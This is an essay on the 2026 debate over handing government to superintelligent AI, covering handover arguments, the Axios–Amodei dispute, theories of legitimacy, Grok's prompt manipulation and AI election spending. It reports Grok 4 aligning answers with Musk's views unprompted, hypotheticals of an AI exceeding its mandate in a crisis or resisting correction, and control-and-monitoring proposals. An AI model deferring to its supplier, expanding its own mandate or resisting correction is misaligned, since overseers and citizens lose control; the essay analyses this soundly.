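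His reasoning changes the alternative to a handover. If refusing would leave the country at 40 instead of 100, because somebody else would build a worse AI, a permanent handover is worthwhile on average once *p* exceeds 31 percent. Two people can therefore agree on how likely an AI is to be aligned and still disagree about handing it power. The man Teslo met would presumably oppose a handover if he thought humans could stay at 100.

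Teslo, a scientist and writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view, as does a larger share of people in core roles inside them. She bases the estimate on conversations, so it may reflect the people she met more than the whole field. It includes both people who welcome a handover and people who dread it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation a "silent consensus" and also says that only some of those who share it think a handover would be good. The alignment researcher Jan Leike has denied being part of any such consensus.

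Teslo objects mainly to the version in which everything goes well. She argues that even optimistic visions of life with superintelligence leave little room for human self-determination, and she thinks the promised utopia would be much closer to a dystopia. Better alignment would not resolve this objection. In the example, she would dispute the 130.

A defender of handover could reply that most people have very little say over their government now. One voter among 50 million almost never changes a result, and she might trade that influence for a cure for her daughter's leukaemia. But together, voters can remove a government they have all come to hate. They would lose that power under the last two of Alexander's proposals, even if life otherwise improved.

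It is also unclear who could consent to a permanent handover. Suppose a country held a referendum and 55 percent voted for one. Unlike people who lose an election, the other 45 percent would never get another vote. Nor would anyone born later, or anyone who voted yes and then changed their mind. Constitutions also bind people who never voted on them, but most include a way to amend them. A handover that expired after ten years unless voters renewed it would meet much of this objection, if the AI could be relied on to give up power.

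Teslo has also pointed out that earlier Silicon Valley companies promised to give individuals more power, while some people building AI now expect it to reduce human agency. She says some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. If she is right, their continued work on AI is poor evidence that they approve of the result.

Zhou approaches the subject through smaller losses. He describes a friend who asked Claude to optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, a game the friend had never run, and who had a new world record a couple of days later. Zhou wasn't delighted, though nobody was harmed and a service provider's customer should have been. He felt the same way when he read Alexander's prompt for a godlike AI.

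### Mowshowitz and the missing alternative

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, opposes handover but thinks its other opponents lack a plan. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence at all, either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. He writes that most AI companies and their leaders know people don't want a handover, and that they talk about democracy and hope somebody, perhaps with help from the new AIs, will work out the rest.

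Any rule that keeps people in charge of much faster systems tends to be unstable. Suppose two rival companies both promise that a person will approve each important decision. Approval takes a day, while the AI alone would take a minute. The first company to drop the rule gains a large advantage, and the other has to follow or lose its customers. Two rival armies would face the same pressure. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon argued, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but organisations that commit to AI have tended to win, so they keep giving more of themselves to it.

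The computer scientist Boaz Barak has offered one of the more developed alternatives. He would use monitoring to help keep humans in control, and aligned AIs to stay ahead of misaligned ones, so that no misaligned AI becomes strong enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz thinks Barak's post is excellent of its kind. But the proposal needs a cap on how fast AI improves, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

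An agreement not to build superintelligence also has a stability problem, since any country that broke it might gain an enormous advantage. Mowshowitz claims only that this option is less doomed than the others, not that it is easy. One practical advantage is that inspectors can find a very large data centre much more easily than they can tell whether an AI in a foreign ministry still takes orders from people. A country that wanted only to delay superintelligence could also combine a limit on building it with Barak's monitoring.

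According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to require AI companies to report how much of their work they have automated. These reports would not stop a handover, but they would let officials see one happening.

### The dispute of November 2026

The argument reached a wider public on 25 November 2026, a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). The article reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, provided it can do so safely. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

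Mills linked this view to past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive:

- In February 2026 he said that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend.
- The same month he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first.
- In November 2024 he said that AI systems could lead scientific research and give orders to humans.
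- In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using judgements derived from human values.

She also reported that he thinks there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

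Amodei replied the same day in a long post on X. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said that AI should be subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, he added that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that Axios stood by its article (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026).

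Amodei's defence depends on distinguishing between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Most of the remarks that Mills collected concern tasks, but the passage about distributing resources concerns governing, because deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. Those decisions involve the same value judgements as setting the weight on equality in an AI-designed tax. Amodei offered the idea as one possibility among several, so the passage is weak evidence that he wants it. Still, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

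The distinction also leaves out the cases in between. An agency may see working out whether a woman on benefits owes A$5,850 as a task, even though to her it is an act of government. Officials could automate thousands of such tasks, each for a sensible reason, without anyone proposing to let AI govern. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, similarly fears that within 5, 10 or 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, although no AI will have formally replaced a government.

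Rival executives presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference. Neither named Anthropic. According to their public statements, all three men oppose handing government to AI.

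Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He argued that they repeat slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much as his. He has a point, but he had his own reasons to sound reassuring, because all three companies compete for the same customers and Anthropic's shares had fallen below their opening price that day.

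What the companies let their systems do is probably better evidence than what their leaders say. Amodei would draw the line at recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, and Anthropic has said it would not be safe to let Claude build the next frontier model without meaningful human oversight and understanding. But Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adopted by June 2026, and more than 90 percent by September. If people review that code carefully, Claude only drafts it, but if they approve nearly all of it after a glance, Anthropic has already handed over more control than its policy suggests.

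### Whether to believe the denial

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. One of them may be Tom Brown, a co-founder, who according to Parekh said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Williams also says that the idea is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has considerable influence at Anthropic.

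Critics have emphasized a 2023 Anthropic slide, made public during a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, looked for evidence against Amodei, and this slide was the closest he found. He doubts that it went through full corporate approval and concludes that the denial matches what Amodei has consistently said in public.

Part of the disagreement is about what "handoverism" means. Williams defines it as giving an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of our species. That describes "God" and perhaps "Night Watchman", but not an AI president whom a legislature could dismiss. Axios wrote of surrendering "some decision-making power". Mowshowitz notes that anyone who uses an AI to write software already does this. Amodei could honestly reject handoverism as Williams defines it while accepting much of what Axios described. On the public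 evidence, Williams has shown that some people at Anthropic expect a handover, but not that Amodei is lying about his own view.

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, raises a different objection, which would hold even if Amodei were sincere. Nobody voted for companies to build machines that could replace people, and Lovely thinks voters would refuse if asked. Nobody voted for many other inventions either, and legislatures can still regulate this one. But Amodei says democratic processes should govern AI, and a vote would offer much less choice once people depend on it.

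### What the public says

Polls can seem to show strong support for government by AI. IE University in Spain ran the 2021 survey that Lechterman cites, in which about half of Europeans supported replacing some politicians with AI. It asked people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. In Spain, 66 percent were in favour.

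The IE survey question combines two proposals, and one of them, having fewer parliamentarians, is popular by itself. In September 2020, about 70 percent of Italian voters voted to cut their parliament by more than a third. Eight months later, 59 percent of Italians in the IE survey liked the idea of fewer parliamentarians and an AI in their place. Some of them may mainly have wanted fewer politicians.

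In its 2019 survey, IE had asked more plainly whether people favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and only 25 percent of Europeans did. The wording probably explains much of the difference, though opinion may have changed in two years and the surveys did not cover exactly the same countries. Both surveys also came before ChatGPT, so few respondents had ever talked to a capable AI.

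By late 2026 the mood in the United States was hostile to handing government to AI. Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the public. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and "not to robots, not to agents". According to Mills, some AI leaders privately complain that talk of turning decisions over to AI is feeding a backlash against the whole industry.

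Some of the polling behind this impression is about data centres rather than government by AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 57 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, and 77 percent worried that data centres would raise the cost of electricity. Someone could hold both views and still want an AI to audit the county's contracts. A useful poll on handover would have to specify which decisions the AI would make and whether people could later vote to take them back, since a person might reasonably accept an AI president for four years but refuse an AI night watchman that could never be removed.

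## Would rule by a more capable AI be legitimate?

Even a well-worded poll showing that most people would accept an AI president wouldn't establish that the AI had a right to rule them, since people sometimes accept rulers who have no such right. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with political philosophers' work on it.

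Suppose a country puts an aligned AI in charge of its roads. The AI sets speed limits, places crossings and decides which drivers lose their licences. It has no other powers, and parliament can end its mandate. After ten years, road deaths have halved and journeys take less time than under the old transport ministry. Does the AI now have the right to tell people how fast to drive?

The philosopher David Estlund (2007) divides this question into one about authority and one about legitimacy in *Democratic Authority*. Authority is the moral power to put people under a duty by giving them a command. Legitimacy, in his narrower sense, is moral permission to issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them. If an AI set a speed limit, the question of authority would be whether a driver on an empty road had a duty to obey it, and the question of legitimacy would include whether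 the police were morally permitted to fine her for speeding.

### From expert to boss

The simplest argument for the AI has three premises:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever people think of them.
2. The AI knows better than anyone else which decisions those are.
3. Whoever knows best should rule.

Estlund accepts the first premise, that some people know better than others what governments should do. He rejects the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and expertise alone isn't enough.

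Estlund argues that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. Even if the pope really did know God's will, atheists could fairly object to the state forcing Catholic doctrine on them. Estlund excludes crazy and vicious views, so a racist's objection to equality doesn't count. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he used this test against the idea that economists should get more votes. Educated people may share some bias that researchers haven't yet thought to control for, and the idea fails the test if a reasonable citizen could suspect this. A cyclist could similarly suspect that the road AI gives too much weight to drivers' time.

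Estlund thinks the quality of decisions matters. If only fairness mattered, a country could flip a coin instead of holding an election. He compares democracy to a jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer. In his view, democracy has authority because it makes better decisions than chance would, and better ones than any other procedure that all reasonable people could accept.

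Estlund doubts that any undemocratic system could pass his test, largely because people can reasonably object to a ranking of citizens into wiser and less wise. An AI ruler might avoid this objection because it would not set some citizens above others, at least not openly. Estlund also argues that a person who would be wrong to refuse an authority is bound by it anyway. If a neighbour who has helped you a great deal needs help with his garage, you can't escape the duty by wrongly saying no. A supporter of the road AI could argue that it is also wrong to refuse a ruler that saves thousands of lives, so people are bound by its authority even if they refuse.

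But parliament could save most of those lives by adopting the AI's recommendations itself. The AI's expertise would then be an excellent reason to listen to it, but not to obey it. The choice between saving lives and requiring human approval would arise only where decisions are too fast or too numerous for anyone to approve.

Jason Brennan, a philosopher who favours giving more political power to knowledgeable people, accepts that experts have no automatic right to rule. He writes on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians that his sister-in-law, a dietitian, can't force him to follow a diet. He argues instead that incompetent people have no right to exercise power over others. For this argument to support rule by AI, human voters would have to count as incompetent merely because the AI is more capable, but a surgeon doesn't become incompetent when a more skilful one moves to town. Even if voters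 lost their right to rule, someone would still have to show that the AI had gained it.

### Recognising the expert

Estlund's test depends on a contested line between reasonable and unreasonable views. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, reaches a similar conclusion without it. An expert's commands help me only if I can tell who the expert is. Suppose a citizen who thinks a question through herself is right 60 percent of the time, a real expert 90 percent and a convincing impostor 30 percent. If she picks the real expert with probability *q*, obeying makes her right with probability

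0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*),

which beats 60 percent only if *q* is above one half.

I can tell whether shoes fit even if I can't make them. Viehoff argues that moral expertise is different because I can check someone's moral judgements only against my own. Anyone can count road deaths, but suppose a lower speed limit would save 40 lives a year and add 30 million hours of driving, or about 86 years for each life saved. People who disagree about whether that trade is worthwhile will also disagree about whether an AI that makes it is wise. Each may have good reason to follow some expert, but they won't settle on the same one, and a political authority has to bind nearly everyone.

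Viehoff gives expertise a smaller role. An office may have authority for another reason, such as drivers' need for a single set of rules, and voters can then sensibly prefer an expert to fill it. The road AI's best claim to authority is probably of this kind. Drivers would be obliged to obey it because parliament had created the office, and its record would be a reason to keep it there, whereas a usurper with an equally good record would have no such claim.

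### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Even an AI that parliament appointed might make decisions nobody could follow. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues as follows:

1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. The more governments rely on algorithms, the less people can take part in public decisions or understand them.
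3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm stores each item wherever there is space. Books may sit beside kitchen goods, and workers can't find anything unless the software plans their route. They know what the system is for but can't follow how it works. Danaher fears that government could gradually become like this as officials adopt one system after another, each for a good reason.

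The first premise depends on how much people must understand. Danaher says they don't have to know every detail of a system, but they must know more than its general purpose and be able to scrutinise the factors behind its decisions. Much of human government also fails this standard, since few citizens can follow a central bank's models or the whole tax code. Danaher replies that our present deference to experts is a compromise we should overcome if we can. He also thinks that good results contribute to legitimacy, as well as good procedures. His argument therefore shows that opacity reduces legitimacy, but that a government might accept this if the benefits were large enough.

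The second premise is partly a technical claim. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that people may overestimate the problem, because many public systems use simple models and researchers have promising ways to explain particular outputs of complex ones. This is a good answer for the systems most agencies use, but it may not apply to an AI whose advantage comes from reasoning that people can't do.

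Governments could resist algocracy by refusing to use such systems. Danaher thinks this would be hard because the technology is everywhere and often goes unnoticed. He thinks it might also be wrong, since algorithms can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and a carefully designed one might be less biased than an official.

The other escape route is accommodation, which means keeping the algorithms while finding ways for people to stay involved. Danaher considers four and doubts them all:

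- **Human review.** Reviewers can't check reasoning that nobody can follow. If only specialists can follow it, citizens have to trust the specialists, and rule by algorithm becomes rule by experts.
- **Enhancing people's minds with drugs or implants.** Modest enhancement would bring more people up to the best human level, which is still too low.
- **Letting citizens record and monitor officials.** Recordings don't help people understand a decision that software made.
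- **Giving everyone an AI partner.** Companies and governments would still have the best data, and most people would depend on someone else to build their partner. In chess teams of humans and computers, success seemed to require the human to defer to the machine. Merging people's brains with computers would avoid this, but it is highly speculative.

He thinks combining review and enhancement is the most promising option. Ten years later, the AI partner looks like the better option, because chatbots can already explain a regulation in plain language and suggest grounds for an appeal. A driver who has lost her licence could ask a rival company's model to criticise the road AI's decision. She would still rely on one AI to judge another, but she could take part in the dispute, which the Amazon worker cannot do.

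### Does an algorithm owe anyone an explanation?

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Mikhail Volkov (2025) disputes the argument that rule by algorithms, or algocracy, is illegitimate because it is opaque. He accepts that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads rulers to violate their duties to the public and the public's rights. In his view, algorithms don't seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant sense, so the standards we use for human rulers apply to them with less force. He concludes that critics of algocracy need a new argument, not that algocracy would be legitimate.

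A minister who takes away a woman's licence without explanation wrongs her, because he owes her his reasons. A flood that closes the road to her house may harm her as much, but it doesn't wrong her, because it has no duties. If the AI is more like the flood than the minister, it violates no duty of its own when it doesn't explain a decision.

But Parliament and the transport ministry owed drivers an explanation before they bought the software, and they can't get rid of that duty by giving the job to something that can't bear it. Robodebt's victims had a claim against the Australian government even though a computer had calculated their debts. Volkov's point is therefore weak against a road AI that a ministry is responsible for, but stronger against an AI that has ruled for generations, when the people who gave it power are dead and no human institution can answer for it.

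### Authority as a service

Danaher's first premise looks weaker if authority doesn't require understanding. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends what he calls the service conception, on which an authority has a claim to your obedience if obeying it makes you more likely to do what you already have reason to do than following your own judgement would. A driver, for example, already has a reason not to kill a child. Suppose she thinks 55 kilometres an hour is safe on a bend, but the AI knows that children cross there at four o'clock and sets the limit at 40. She is more likely to avoid killing a child if she obeys the limit than if she trusts her own judgement.

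The command is meant to replace her judgement on the matter. If she obeyed only the limits she agreed with, she would be back to making her own mistakes. She doesn't need to understand how the AI chose the number, as long as she can tell that its limits work better than her guesses.

Under Raz's theory, an AI could have wider authority than any human government. He accepts that a state's authority varies from person to person, so a leading pharmacologist may not be bound by its rules on drug safety if she knows better. An AI that knew better than every pharmacologist would not have this gap in its authority. The theory makes an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves even if they decide badly, such as whom to marry. Anyone who thinks a nation's constitution is such a matter can accept an AI's authority over road rules and still reject an AI that writes the constitution.

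Critics of the theory object that it overlooks the special connection between a government and its people. Even if Denmark would write better traffic laws for Germany than the Bundestag does, Germans don't seem to owe Denmark obedience. Raz considers whether consent or community membership could supply the connection. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the theory can't explain why a democratic decision should bind people apart from its useful results. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test misses what makes a democracy legitimate. If these objections are right, an AI could pass the test and still lack the right to rule.

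Unelected experts already hold power in central banks and constitutional courts. Most voters couldn't follow central bankers' reasoning, yet elected politicians gave them control of interest rates, partly because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. Many people regard this as legitimate, so unelected expert rule can't be illegitimate in itself. However, central banks get their authority from elected bodies, which set their goals, question their leaders and can replace them. The comparison supports rule by an AI under similar control, but not by one that nobody could dismiss.

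### Pettit and the kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life, whether or not they use it. A slave whose master never gives him an order is therefore still unfree, because he lives as he likes only with his master's permission. People under a superintelligent ruler would be in the same position if they had no effective way to stop it from doing what it liked, even if it made them all healthy and rich. Evidence that the ruler was benevolent wouldn't make them free, because they would still need its permission to live as they liked.

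An army could overthrow almost any government, but this standard need not condemn almost every country, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and generals know it. Livermore, in The Regulatory Review, points out that the founders of the United States assumed human institutions would naturally resist in this way. An AI that controlled the police and the courts through copies of itself would not meet this resistance.

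People also value things other than non-domination. A patient under anaesthetic accepts being completely in the surgeon's power for the sake of the operation. But the operation ends, and the surgeon answers to a hospital and the law. Pettit's objection is therefore weak against a road AI that parliament really can switch off, but strong against two of the 2026 handover proposals, the night watchman and the god, because people could not remove them.

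### Rost's six requirements

Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, combines these objections into a test in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). He applies it to a single superintelligence with a limited mandate. Lower levels of government keep all other powers. The arrangement must be renewed regularly, and humans can override or dissolve it. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

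He first tries each requirement on an existing case in which the people in charge, or their tools, know more than the people affected.

| Requirement | Existing case | Problem with a superintelligence | What a solution needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | A secret risk formula in American sentencing: judges may use it, with warnings | People may be unable to follow its reasons | New theory |
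| Accountability | Central banks: mostly pass | Overseers can't evaluate its answers | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Roman dictators: gave up power while limits held | It could resist correction | Technical progress |
| Non-domination | European Commission: many legal checks, little political contest | Its abilities give it uncontrolled power | New theory |
| Subsidiarity (deciding at the lowest level that works) | National parliaments' objections to EU laws: heard but not binding | It does everything better, so its mandate grows | Better institutions |
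| Resilience | Financial rules after 2008: more layers, weak enforcement | One failure affects everything | Better institutions |

In an emergency, the Romans gave one man full power for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended the crisis in 16 days and resigned. Correction used to depend on constraints like those on Cincinnatus, who had a reputation to protect and lived among people who could punish him if he stayed in power. Rost notes that modern emergency powers have tended to last longer and spread further.

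Rost describes three ways an AI's limited mandate could grow without any seizure of power. Legislators might see how well the AI manages roads and vote to give it railways, then energy. The AI might exceed its mandate in a crisis and get approval afterwards because its intervention worked. Or it might show that one problem can't be separated from another; road deaths, for example, also depend on alcohol laws and hospital funding. Each step could be sensible and democratic, but together they would leave elected governments with little to do.

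Rost thinks institutions might solve this problem with precise limits that an independent body enforces. Having several AIs check one another could reduce the danger of a single failure. He argues that the other two structural failures need theories that don't yet exist. Philosophers who say that power must rest on reasons all citizens can assess have always assumed that citizens could follow those reasons. Pettit, who says people must be able to contest a ruler's decisions, similarly assumes that they can recognise a bad one.

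Part of this problem may be temporary. Rost distinguishes opacity, where we lack the tools to see an AI's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where we could see all of it and still not follow it. He concedes that if the problem is only opacity, engineers could solve it and we would not need a new theory of legitimacy.

The checks on today's institutions can make up for one another. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a new one. With a superintelligence, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all depend on whether people could evaluate what it does, so an abuse too subtle for people to recognize would get past all three checks.

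### Equal minds, or the power to dismiss?

Rost argues that government has always presupposed that rulers and ruled have roughly equal mental ability. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the ruler well enough for the checks to work, so it is true by definition that the checks fail when the gap is radical. He needs to show that greater intelligence would create such a gap, and that probably depends on the task.

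Rost also considers the objection that an AI was bound to fail a test taken from democratic theory. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results, so the test isn't rigged against unelected power in general. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that all six requirements are necessary. He would reject a proposal for failing any one of them, though he concedes that real institutions don't meet all six perfectly.

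People often control others who are much better than they are at a job. An amateur who couldn't find a grandmaster's moves can still see who won. Similarly, citizens could check the road AI's results without following its reasoning. They could count deaths, measure journey times, and leave some randomly chosen districts under human management for comparison.

Rost answers that a superintelligence could influence the measures, and might be the only one able to tell whether they still captured what people cared about. For example, road deaths might fall because the new roads were so unpleasant to cross that old people stayed at home. But their families would notice that without superhuman intelligence. Rost's answer is more persuasive for harms that take decades to appear, and for goals on which people disagree, where, as Viehoff argues, citizens have no common result to check.

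Citizens must also be able to act on their judgment of a ruler. A client can dismiss a lawyer who is far cleverer than she is because courts, banks and other lawyers will support her, and they are as capable as he is. Citizens who wanted to dismiss a superintelligence might have no equally capable ally, except perhaps another AI. So people may need a comparable mind on their side to remove a ruler, even if they don't need one to judge it. They would need that help less if the AI controlled only road signs and licences and the country still employed engineers who could run the roads without it.

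Rost himself suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by its results. Parliament could decide how many hours of driving time a life is worth, let the AI set speed limits for five years, and then vote on whether to renew its mandate. A national budget would be much harder to hand over this way, because dividing money between schools and pensions is almost entirely a matter of deciding how much each is worth, and parliament would keep that kind of decision for itself.

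## Who controls the governing AI

A parliament that lets an AI set speed limits for five years also gives power to the people who run the AI. Engineers train the model. Somebody writes its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every task. A company owns the computers and could swap in a different model overnight. Somebody can also switch the service off, as OpenAI did with the chatbot that stood for mayor of Cheyenne. A haulage firm that wanted higher limits on country roads would gain little by paying the transport minister, who no longer sets them, but could gain a lot from an ally in any of these positions.

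### How xAI changed Grok's answers

The best-documented example of such influence is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok does not govern anyone, but many users of Musk's social network X ask it to settle their arguments. During 2025, people at xAI changed Grok's system prompt several times, and its political answers changed with it.

In February 2025, users found that a new instruction stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not absorbed xAI's culture, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone added an instruction about "white genocide" in South Africa. For a few hours, Grok kept raising the subject in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's statistics (404 Media's *Why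 Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025)). xAI said that the change broke its policies and had bypassed its review process (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)).

The July changes were company policy. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, PolitiFact reports. Soon afterwards, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to Fortune (2025). It also praised Hitler. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction for a few days.

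To measure the overall effect, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under each of its old prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. Musk could therefore change Grok's answers quickly, but not always in the direction he wanted.

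Musk had more success changing particular answers. When Grok called misinformation the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would fix this by morning, and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025)).

xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. On the same questions, its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that most of the slant came from a few sentences in the prompt, which cost almost nothing to write.

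The changes came to light because Grok answers in public, so users could compare answers, and because xAI publishes its prompts, so the reporters could rebuild old versions. An AI that decided on driving licences might allow neither, since each driver would see only her own decision letter.

Reading the prompt would also miss some kinds of influence. In July 2025, xAI found that when users asked its new model Grok 4 for its opinion, the model sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said and aligned its answer with that. No one had instructed it to do this. It had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should agree with xAI. The company then added a line to the prompt telling it to rely on independent analysis, as Willison (2025) reports. A government's AI might likewise defer to its supplier without anyone there asking it to.

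### AI companies' money in the 2026 elections

The companies that could supply a governing AI already spend heavily to influence the governments that would buy and regulate it. In the 2026 US midterm elections, much of this money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It reported receiving $50.3 million between August and December 2025 and another $25 million in the first three months of 2026 in its official filings (Leading the Future, 2026). Four people gave almost all of this. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

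The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets most of its known funding from Anthropic. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that critics say the policies it supports would also help Anthropic's business. The network's parent nonprofit does not have to name its donors and passes money to three super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million on condition that none of it influences federal elections. The nonprofit can still use that money for its other work, which lets it spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

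Published totals of the AI industry's political spending differ because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts donations, including those to groups that hide their donors. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, tallies spending on congressional races. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) and Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, cover lobbying.

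| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donations from AI developers and leading figures to allied groups before the midterms | over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| All AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | Stan |
| Leading the Future's share of that spending | $37.6 million | Citation Needed |
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, July to September 2026 | about $7.5 million | POGO |
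| Federal lobbying by Meta, July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |

The campaign spending achieved little at the polls. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's network spent about $5 million on the Republican Senate candidate. She lost to her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

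The industry became more cautious after the New York primary. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks' advertisements also followed local tastes. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found that one praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

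Campaign Legal Center argues that such spending drowns out ordinary Americans, and that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. The midterms provide little support for this in elections, because the two networks opposed each other in their most expensive race and voters often ignored both. But Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, whose winners will vote on AI bills and may remember who helped them. Companies also lobby between elections. Six technology companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, about three for every five members of Congress, according to Issue One (2026).

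An AI needs no campaign money, so donors in general would probably have less influence over its decisions than over a politician's, but its supplier could have much more. Leading the Future spent over $8 million to oppose a candidate for one of the 435 House seats. It had to report the spending, and anyone could watch its advertisements. The supplier of an AI used by a whole legislature could influence many votes by changing a sentence in a prompt, and no election law would require it to report the change. The supplier might also have won the contract with help from politicians it had supported.

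### The first project to build AGI

Election spending would hardly matter if one AI project became more powerful than any government. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at practically all mental work, could become the world's government without anyone planning it.

The project has to decide whom its AGI should obey, and the easiest choice is its own governing board. If the AGI then helps to build superintelligence quickly, the board would control a system that might run almost the whole economy, raise an army and prevent anyone else from building a rival. The board could choose to share its power, but it would make that choice alone. Some people advocate a voluntary handover to AI, but nobody outside the project would have agreed to this one.

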